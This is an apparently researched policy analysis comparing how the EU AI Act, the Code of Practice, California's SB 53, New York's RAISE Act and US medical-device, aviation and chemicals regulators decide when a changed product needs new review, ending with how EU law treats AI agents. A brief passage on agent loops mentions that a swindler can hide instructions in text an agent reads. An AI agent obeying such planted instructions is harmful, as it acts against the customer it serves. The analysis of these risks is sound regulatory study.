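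The one-third test has at least two gaps. Suppose three companies modify a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in turn, each adding 9 × 10^24. Together they add 90% of the original compute, but none reaches a third, and the guidelines have no explicit rule for adding up successive changes. Or suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The total passes the Act's 10^25 threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the company isn't a provider under the test. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the risk had changed significantly, or use its separate power to designate the model.

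These rules appear to be unchanged since July 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines still dated them 18 July 2025 and listed no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates in 2026 for them but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so the dates look like a mistake. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has since explained that responsibility can shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The compute threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026. If the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold, the substitute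 threshold for systemic-risk models will rise with it.

### What the Code of Practice requires when a model changes

The lifecycle rule would be a serious weakness if a provider had to reassess risk only when it released a new model, because it could improve one model for years without reassessing it. The EU's voluntary code for providers of systemic-risk models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, largely avoids this. Its safety and security chapter treats versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as the same model, but attaches duties to the changes themselves. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof.

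Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in its safety framework. It can base them on elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. For example, a company might test the model again whenever it doubles the time the model may spend on a task, or before it gives the model a new class of tools. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment or a full one.

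Before release, the company must also write a model report for the AI Office that explains why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, whether through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. They also include a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

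If the company changes the model deliberately and the change calls for an updated report, it has to finish both the report and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. It has five business days after approving the update to give the AI Office access. The office can allow up to 15 more if the company is acting in good faith and submits an interim report.

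This covers much of what the lifecycle rule leaves out. A provider may have to complete a full assessment before connecting its own agent to customers' bank accounts, because the connection changes the model's affordances even though it doesn't create a new model. The weak point is the word "materially", because the provider makes the initial judgment of what is material and has a commercial reason to decide that an update is routine.

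Another part of the Code makes that judgment easier to check. In its original report, the company has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For example, it might write that its conclusion depends on the model failing most hacking tasks that take an expert more than a day. An official could then compare a later test result with that sentence without first deciding whether the updated model is of a new type. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar procedure to regulators, except that here the company writes down the assumptions.

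Companies must also send an updated report at least every six months for any of their most capable models on the market. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A regular deadline helps catch gradual improvement, since a company could make 20 small updates in six months without judging any one of them material.

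A third exception to the six-month update is for "similarly safe or safer" models. This is perhaps the closest thing in the EU's rules to a formal category of incremental improvement. Under Appendix 2.2, the company compares the model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time, and has to meet three conditions:

- It doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
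- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

Suppose an updated model is better at finding software flaws but no better at biology. It could be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, so the company would need independent outside evaluators only for the cyber tests. The company would still owe the six-month update, because the exception to that requirement applies only if the model qualifies on every risk. If the company instead only gives the model a payment account, the model's benchmark scores stay the same, but the company still has to consider the new affordance under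 the third condition.

The choice of reference model is a weaker part of the scheme. Normally a reference model must have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without one, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore use an older, less thoroughly tested model as evidence that a newer one was safe.

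### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The one-third rule is separate from the EU's similarly named test for "substantial modification", which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

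The two tests can produce opposite results for the same update. Suppose a recruitment company replaces the model in its ranking software with a later version from the same provider. Under the lifecycle rule, the later version counts as the same model. Under the other test, the system may need a new conformity assessment if the new version changes how candidates are ranked in a way that the company hadn't planned for and that affects the software's accuracy. This second test applies to the original provider as well as to outsiders, and a change can meet it without further training.

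Purpose matters as much as performance. If a company takes a general chatbot and sells it for screening job applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if it doesn't change the parameters. Draft Commission guidance from May 2026 relies heavily on how a provider describes its product. According to Mayer Brown, a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

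The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by other EU laws. Operators of systems already in service by those dates generally have to meet the duties only if the design later changes significantly. Whether the duties apply to an old recruitment tool could therefore depend on how much its design has changed.

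### Four changes to the same model

Suppose a provider trains a systemic-risk model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a third of the original training compute is 10^25 FLOP. The provider changes the model first, followed by three other companies.

| Change | Share of original compute | Does a new provider appear? | Who owes what for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training | 50% | No | The provider updates its documentation and risk assessment |
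| An outside firm adds 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No, if the firm knows or can estimate the original figure | The provider keeps its duties for the original model, and the firm has none |
| Another firm adds 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | The firm takes on systemic-risk duties for its modified model |
| A third firm adds only tools and a scaffold | 0% | No | The provider may have to update its report, and the firm owes only duties for systems |

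In the first case, the total rises to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the provider still has one model. It should already have notified the Commission when it learned the model would pass 10^25, and the guidelines don't require a second notice for a higher total. If it has signed the Code and the extra training materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, it has to complete a full assessment before releasing the update. An outsider that did the same training would become a provider.

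The firm in the second case stays under the limit only if it knows or can estimate the original model's compute. If it can do neither, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 applies, and the firm's 5 × 10^24 exceeds it, which would make the firm the provider of a systemic-risk model. Any sound estimate of at least 1.5 × 10^25 for the original would be enough to avoid this.

That estimate should be easy for a downloadable model whose developer has published its size and the amount of training data, but harder for a closed model that customers can adjust only through the provider's online service. But in that case it isn't clear who has modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding this, which could make the provider responsible for training that a customer ordered.

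In the third case, the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, even if training has not started. It must also evaluate the modified model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under the guidelines, the safety duties for systemic-risk models apply in full, while the technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need only cover the modification. The European Commission's FAQ describes a modifier's obligations more narrowly, as limited to documenting the modification. The original provider remains responsible for the original model.

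This firm's 40% is also close enough to the threshold that an error in the compute estimate could change the result. If the true original compute were 30% higher than 3 × 10^25, a third of it would be 1.3 × 10^25, and the firm's modification would fall below the threshold. A firm that wanted to avoid the duties would have an incentive to choose a high estimate for the original compute and a low one for its own. The second firm's 17% would stay below a third even if the original estimate were 30% too high.

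The fourth firm has used no training compute, so it can't become a provider of the model under the one-third rule. It does provide a system and may owe a system provider's duties, such as making sure people know they are dealing with AI. The original provider may have to update its report if it has signed the Code and learns that its model is now part of a much more capable agent. The Code also requires it to test the model with scaffolds and tools similar to those it expects customers to use, so it may already have tested a comparable agent. But the Code binds only signatories, and the scaffold firm has no duty under it to tell the provider what it has built.

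This last change could easily improve capability the most. If the extra training in the other cases worked like ordinary pre-training, it would have the same effect as raising the original compute by between 17% and 50%. On a given test, a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would make the product perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, almost seven times the total in the first case. LATS exceeded that gain on one programming test, but with an older model and far more inference compute, so a leading model today might gain much less.

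Additional training can also be far more effective than ordinary pre-training. By Epoch AI's estimates, an outside firm could turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model while staying well below the one-third threshold. The rule would not cover one of the largest improvements of recent years, even though much of it came from training.

The case for the one-third rule is much like the case for using a compute threshold as a first filter. Most companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes couldn't carry out a systemic-risk assessment, and under the rule they know in advance that they don't have to.

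### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not use a fixed percentage. Both apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which the laws call frontier developers. SB 53 already applies. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

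California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same two triggers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws let the developer publish the report on the day of release.

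Unlike the EU guidelines, SB 53 and the RAISE Act can require a new report when a developer changes its own model. It matters less under these laws whether the result is new or modified, because both lead to the same kind of report. It matters more whether a modification is substantial, which neither statute defines. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the RAISE Act instead requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". SB 53 has a matching requirement.

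This lets companies choose criteria that suit their technology, and they can include tools or inference compute, which a legislature might have overlooked. Publication also allows outsiders to compare companies and criticise a lax standard. But if two companies made the same change, only one might have to report it. Smaller frontier developers have even more freedom, because California's framework duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a definition the state reviews every year, according to the National Law Review. A smaller developer has to report substantial modifications without having to publish what it thinks the phrase means.

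None of the four changes described above would come under either state's law, since even the largest total, 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is less than half of 10^26. If the original model and each addition were ten times larger, the results would differ from the EU's in several ways:

- The provider's extra training, now 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would probably count as a substantial modification under any reasonable framework, so it would have to publish a new report.
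- The firm that added 1.2 × 10^26 would have used more than the threshold amount by itself, so it would probably count as a frontier developer.
- The firm that added 5 × 10^25 is harder to place. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning towards a model's total, but someone could dispute whether a company that only fine-tunes a frontier model has "trained" it.
- The scaffold firm would owe nothing under the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers.

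If the frontier developer built the scaffold itself, the answer would be less certain, because both laws refer to a modified version of a model and the scaffold would leave the model's parameters unchanged. A developer whose framework covered new tools would publish a report before connecting its model to customers' bank accounts. If the framework covered only further training, the developer could connect the model without publishing a report, and it isn't clear that doing so would break either law.

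## How medicine, aviation and chemicals regulators separate changes from new products

US regulators of medical devices, aircraft and chemicals have spent decades deciding whether a changed product needs a new review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares a new medical device with an older one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks, among other things, whether the assumptions behind an aircraft's last approval still hold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks at how a company will use a known chemical. None of the three relies on a single measure of size, unlike the EU, which counts the training compute used to modify an AI model.

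### Comparing a medical device with an older one

Most medium-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which takes its name from a section of the law. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove from scratch that its device is safe and effective. It chooses a similar device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains the decision as a series of questions:

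1. Does a legally marketed predicate exist?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source?
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
5. If they don't, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The fourth question comes closest to the distinction between an incremental improvement and a new capability type. FDA staff look for a significant safety or effectiveness concern that didn't apply to the predicate. In one of the agency's examples, a laser for dissecting embryos does the same job as a mechanical tool, but its heat might harm the embryo, a risk that the mechanical tool didn't have. A urinary catheter with a built-in thermometer can stay on the 510(k) route because neither part affects the risks of the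 other.

Under the second question, some large differences of degree can count as new intended uses. FDA can find a new intended use if a change raises an issue that the predicate didn't raise, or could significantly increase a concern that it did. The agency pays particular attention when a device moves from hospital to home, from adults to children, or from periodic to continuous monitoring. If a manufacturer wants to use a surgical device inside the body but the predicate treats only external injuries, the earlier review may not have covered infection well enough.

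A device that fails the second question, or raises different questions under the fourth, can't use the 510(k) route. If its risks are low enough, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks FDA to create a new device type with its own controls. Later manufacturers can use that device as a predicate. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

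De Novo lets the FDA classify a new type of device without a new law, though the paperwork can be slow. In June 2026, the FDA published an order putting a type of machine-learning imaging software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, but the classification had applied since February 2023 (FDA, 2026).

The manufacturer always bears the burden of proof, but that burden is much lighter on the 510(k) route because FDA partly relies on its earlier decision about the predicate. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to find a convenient predicate. Some have tried a "split predicate", which combines the intended use of one device with the technology of another. FDA doesn't allow this because nobody has reviewed that technology for that use.

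A long chain of comparisons is harder to police. Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 tumours, and FDA lets each new version find up to two fewer than the one before it. The fifth successor could then find as few as 80. Metal-on-metal hip implants are the usual cautionary example. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, says that failing to appreciate the differences between successive implants had disastrous effects on patients.

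The FDA rarely rejects a 510(k) application because of the fourth question, and only about 10% of its findings that a device is not equivalent are due to a new intended use. Perhaps most device changes are incremental, or manufacturers with unusual devices know to choose another route. But we would also expect these figures if comparing a new product with an older one tends to make the new one look familiar.

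### Approving AI updates in advance

Developers want to keep improving AI software after FDA has cleared it, so FDA can approve a set of future changes along with the original device, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

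Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first of these plans emerged as early as 2020, so FDA had tried them on real products before Congress authorised them in December 2022.

FDA recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of modifications (FDA Law Blog, 2025), and these must stay within the device's intended use (Healthcare Dive). Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces, later manufacturers who use a device with a plan as their predicate must compare their own device with the version FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. This stops a change that FDA hasn't individually reviewed from becoming the standard for the next product.

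A recent example is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines anatomy on medical scans to help clinicians plan radiotherapy. GE HealthCare (2026) announced in June that FDA had cleared the software with a plan. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026), the plan will help the company add models for more parts of the body and more kinds of scan. FDA looks closely at whether a change of body part creates a new intended use. Such a change presumably fits in this plan because the software's job stays the same and the company can check each new model against outlines drawn by experts.

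Generative AI fits the scheme less well. FDA published a discussion paper on it in August 2026, though the agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency is concerned that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing (quoted in Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The discussion paper also lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as a risk. That uncertainty makes the second 510(k) question harder to answer.

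Updates are a problem too, because the device manufacturer may not control them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that plans depend on specifying changes in advance, while a generative system may change through its prompts, its data retrieval or the underlying model. If another company supplies that model, it may update it without telling the manufacturer much. FDA asks whether model developers could voluntarily file confidential technical details with the agency for device manufacturers to cite. The manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device is safe.

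One proposal is to use prerelease tests as a baseline and repeat them after each change. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this trade, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of a model and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, so it has a commercial interest in lighter premarket requirements. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has suggested a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

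A company can make a language model fit the existing regulatory route by restricting what it does. In December 2025, FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a language model, through a 510(k). Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The restriction makes the intended use clear, but it also removes much of the model's generality.

### Aircraft certificates and the 737 MAX

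The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. If a manufacturer changes the design so extensively that the FAA needs a substantially complete investigation of whether the aircraft meets the rules, federal regulations require a new certificate. Otherwise the manufacturer can apply to amend the old one.

Even if a manufacturer needs only an amended certificate, a significant change to an aircraft generally has to meet current safety standards instead of the original ones. There are exceptions for unaffected parts and for cases where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. The FAA also has to consider earlier design changes, which in principle prevents a manufacturer from dividing a large change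 into small ones.

The assumptions test closely resembles the idea of a new capability type. It works only if the manufacturer tells the FAA enough about the new function for someone to notice that an assumption has failed, and this didn't happen with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the 737's 1967 type certificate. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on one sensor, and false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

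Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX look familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move from the older 737. The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report describes the minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees warned that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing function.

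Official reviews disagreed about how much the classification of the whole aircraft mattered. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The reviewers thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had known the details, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. They recommended assessing every change for its effects on the whole aircraft.

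A special committee appointed by the US Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that a new type certificate wouldn't necessarily have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. That is plausible because Boeing could have described MCAS just as misleadingly in an application for a new certificate. A new certificate would probably have forced Boeing to meet some newer standards, such as those for crew alerts, but the more damaging error was to treat MCAS as a small extension of something the FAA already knew.

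Other causes of the 737 MAX crashes had little to do with classification. Boeing designed MCAS so that a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a failure within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't tested this assumption with all the alarms pilots would face at once. Indonesian investigators also identified maintenance and crew errors in the first crash. The House committee blamed commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and weak FAA oversight. Boeing had to show that the MAX met the rules, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

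Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a crew command, including its intended functions and how it can fail. The Act limits the FAA's power to delegate checks on critical systems until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It also required the FAA to re-examine the rules for amended certificates, but still let manufacturers use those certificates.

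The disclosure rule would be the easiest part for an AI regulator to copy. A developer knows whether its agent can spend money or send messages without a person's approval, and an official can ask. But aircraft regulators can also rely on flight tests, well-understood physics and a fairly stable design. An AI developer may not know all the ways its model can fail, so even an honest disclosure could leave out the most important one.

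### New uses of a known chemical

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before making a chemical that isn't on the agency's inventory. A chemical on the inventory normally needs no such notice, but EPA can issue a significant new use rule for it. A company must then notify EPA at least 90 days before making or processing the chemical for a use the rule covers, and since 2016 it has also had to wait for the agency to decide whether the use poses an unreasonable risk.

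EPA has to write the rule first, but it doesn't have to prove that the new use is harmful. It considers the likely production volume, how the use would change the type, size and duration of people's exposure, and how companies would handle and dispose of the chemical. A company planning the new use then supplies the information it has, usually without running new tests. If this isn't enough to judge the risk, EPA can restrict the use or require testing.

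The closest AI equivalent is giving a known model new tools. When a company moves a chemical from a sealed factory process to a household spray, the molecules stay the same, but many more people come into contact with them. Connecting a chatbot to a payment account is a similar change. A rule of this kind could require any company to give notice before connecting a general-purpose model to customers' payment accounts, even if making the connection used no training compute.

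Such a rule would also apply to companies that only build scaffolds, which are not providers of the model under the EU's one-third test. EPA's rules apply to companies that process a chemical as well as those that make it. A supplier generally has to tell its customers about the rule or have good reason to think they already know, unless it submits a notice itself. The AI rule could likewise require a model's developer to tell business customers which connections require notice.

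A company can avoid the rule by starting the use early enough, because EPA can't call a use "new" once it is under way. To stop companies from rushing to start during the consultation, the agency usually sets the cut-off at the date it proposes the rule. Imported finished goods are another common gap, because they are generally exempt unless the rule specifically includes them.

Asbestos is an example of how acting late makes regulation harder. A 2019 rule required companies to notify the EPA before they restarted certain abandoned uses, such as vinyl-asbestos floor tiles. The rule couldn't cover uses that companies had never stopped, so the EPA needed a separate and much longer process for those. It didn't ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main type of asbestos, until 2024. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it waited until thousands of companies had connected agents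 to bank accounts.

EPA can partly avoid predicting every use because some of its rules cover any use other than the one the original manufacturer described. This works for an industrial chemical with a few known purposes, but it wouldn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, whose customers find new uses every day. An AI regulator could instead apply the same method to affordances. A developer would list the kinds of tools and accounts its model may use, and would have to notify the regulator of anything outside the list.

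### The same agent under three tests

The three approaches lead to different conclusions about the same product. The table applies a rough version of each to the flight-booking agent. It assumes that the earlier product was a chatbot and that regulators had relied on customers to check the chatbot's work.

| Change | Device-style comparison | Aircraft-style assumptions | Chemicals-style new use |
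|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends better flights | Equivalent, if the data support it | Not significant | No notice |
| The company adds a payment account | Different question: can a swindler make it pay? | Significant, because nobody has to press "pay" | Notice, if the rule lists payments |
| The agent goes from 90% to 99% success per step, and customers stop checking | Probably equivalent, since it does the same job better | Significant, if someone recorded that customers check | No notice, unless the rule also counts the number of purchases |

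All three tests can detect when an agent gains access to a payment account, but only the aircraft-style test has a good chance of detecting the gradual change in the last row. That test also takes the most work for a regulator, who has to write down the assumptions behind each approval and find out when they stop being true. The chemicals-style test is the easiest to administer, since an official can usually tell whether an agent has access to a payment account.

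### Whether these models suit AI

AI policy researchers have most often drawn comparisons with the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments should learn from the agency's oversight of high-risk devices and require developers to show that their models are safe throughout the product's life. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that simple approval rules would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies contribute to one system. But they suggest that better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable.

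According to Eglovitch, FDA's paper cites two studies by medical researchers that call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current medical device regulation. The studies propose regulating it more like a doctor, with exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Regulators would then not need a complete list of uses, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every possible patient. But an AI supplier can replace a model in an afternoon, much faster than a doctor is likely to change noticeably after passing an exam.

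The most serious obstacle seems to be the lack of a fixed intended use. Without one, a regulator can't say which older product is a fair comparison or what an adequate test would cover. FDA deals with this by regulating the finished device rather than the model alone, which works when a company sells a product for a particular medical purpose. It helps much less with a general assistant that a customer might ask about both a rash and a mortgage.

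The speed of updates is probably more manageable. GovAI counted about four language-model releases a month from four companies. If each release required 90 days' notice, about 12 notices would be open at any time. FDA handles roughly 3,000 510(k) submissions a year, so an agency with enough staff could handle that many. The bigger problem would be a three-month wait for every routine improvement, including security fixes. Change control plans could remove most of that wait for changes a developer can specify and test in advance, such as a faster model with the same access to tools.

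A plan would still need a test to show when an update had exceeded the plan's limits. For software that outlines organs, experts can measure how far an outline is from the correct one. For a general-purpose agent, the developer could at least commit to limits that are easy to check, such as no new types of account and no payments above a set amount. Limits on the model's abilities would be much harder to enforce, because a model can gain an ability that the agreed tests don't measure.

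## Applying the tests to agentic AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent. Legislators negotiated the Act before companies sold capable agents widely, so officials have to fit agents into categories written for AI in general. Most researchers agree with the European Commission that agents fit these categories. It is harder to say whether the duties attached to them still work when a system takes actions instead of only answering questions.

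### Competing definitions

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven official, academic and corporate descriptions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers. It then defines an agentic system as one that pursues set goals by taking in context, planning, and acting in several steps through tools, other systems and other agents. Under this definition, people intervene very little after setting the objective, though the system adapts to their feedback and works within instructions and guardrails.

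Some official definitions are much narrower. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, reserves "agentic AI" for software that coordinates several agents, and a Commission report also defines it as a multi-agent system. Osmond and Jego object that one model with tools and permission to change a live database is already agentic. They also criticise New South Wales for defining agents as software that learns continuously. Most deployed agents use a model with fixed parameters, and their "memory" is software that finds saved text and adds it to the next input.

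The Commission also has a broader definition, on a help page titled European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Under this definition, an agent takes input from its environment and carries out actions that may interact with or affect that environment, such as calling another program. The three definitions give different results for simple products:

| Product | Osmond and Jego's "agentic AI" | EDPS's "agentic AI" | Commission help page's "AI agent" |
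|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that only answers questions | No | No | No |
| A chatbot that looks up the weather | Probably not | No | Yes |
| The flight-booking agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program that directs separate flight, hotel and payment agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A law that put duties on "agentic AI" could therefore miss the flight-booking agent or cover a weather chatbot, depending on whose definition the drafters copied. Osmond and Jego's definition wouldn't settle every case either, because "minimal" intervention is a matter of degree. They also use words such as "planning" that they criticise others for applying to software.

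*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) instead lists five traits: planning, using outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing something outside the system, and adjusting the plan to the results. The fourth is probably the most useful to a regulator. The weather chatbot doesn't have it, and an official can check for it by looking at the software's permissions.

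### What changes when a model works in a loop

After a chatbot gives a single response to a question, nothing else happens until a person acts. An agent's scaffold instead feeds each result back to the model, which writes its next request without waiting for a person.

An early mistake can now affect everything that follows. If the agent misreads the date of the flight, it may book the hotel for the wrong night too. Text from strangers also enters the model's input, so a swindler can hide an instruction in it. Since nobody wrote the steps in advance, a tester can't check them all.

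Osmond and Jego think that running a model in a loop makes a difference in kind, and that the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" obscures this. Even a small, old model can be highly agentic if it runs in a loop with access to a database, while the largest model has no agency if it only writes text. They want regulators to inspect the instructions, permissions and code around the model, which a compute threshold doesn't measure.

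That seems to be the right place to look, but the degree of risk still depends on what the loop has permission to do. Osmond and Jego also go too far when they argue that a developer can foresee none of an agent's intermediate actions. A company that connects an agent to a payment account can foresee a wrong payment, even if it can't predict which web page will cause one.

### The Commission's position and its guidance since July 2026

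The European Commission states that "AI agents are not a separate category of AI under the AI Act". It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. It therefore concludes that the Act's definitions of general-purpose models and AI systems are sufficient for agents, and that the rules for both apply. The Commission points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, the transparency rules, the high-risk duties where they apply, and the duties for systemic-risk models. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

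Nannini and colleagues agree that the definitions cover agents. They say legislators defined AI by its function so that they wouldn't have to update the definition for each new architecture. An agent operates with some autonomy, infers what to do from its input, and influences physical or virtual environments, so it meets every part of the definition.

The European Commission has since written specific instructions for agents without creating a category for them. Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, add that an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. It should identify itself to that person again at key steps, such as authorising a payment. A provider that can't tell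 whether its agent will interact with other people should build it to disclose that it is AI whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

If Ben's Dot emails a grocer about a missing delivery, it should therefore say it is an AI agent acting for Ben. If it only exchanges data with the grocer's ordering software and the output isn't meant to reach a person, this duty doesn't apply. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content covers what people can perceive but not an agent's intermediate steps, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, when the transparency rules took effect.

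The duty to name the customer seems to go further than the text of Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could ask a court to reject that part. The duty also reduces customers' privacy. A landlord has good reason to know who is behind an agent negotiating a lease, but a clinic doesn't need Ben's name to tell his Dot when it opens.

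None of this amounts to full guidance on agents. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists planned guidelines on high-risk classification, transparency, incident reporting and responsibilities along the value chain, but none specifically on agents. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation on high-risk classification to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

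Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write them, set a target of the last quarter of 2026. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement once the EU has formally cited the standard. The drafts do address agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the cybersecurity draft gives the example of an email assistant that may need permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

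### Which duties an agent triggers

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine kinds of use and work out which laws apply to each. Most of these agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design says little about their legal duties. What matters is the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects. Four of their nine categories show how much the results vary:

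| Agent | Position under the AI Act | Other EU rules it may trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent that ranks CVs | High-risk | Data protection law, including its rules on automated decisions |
| Clinical agent that suggests diagnoses | High-risk if it counts as a medical device | Medical device law and protections for health data |
| Coding agent | Transparency duties | Cyber Resilience Act, if its code goes into digital products |
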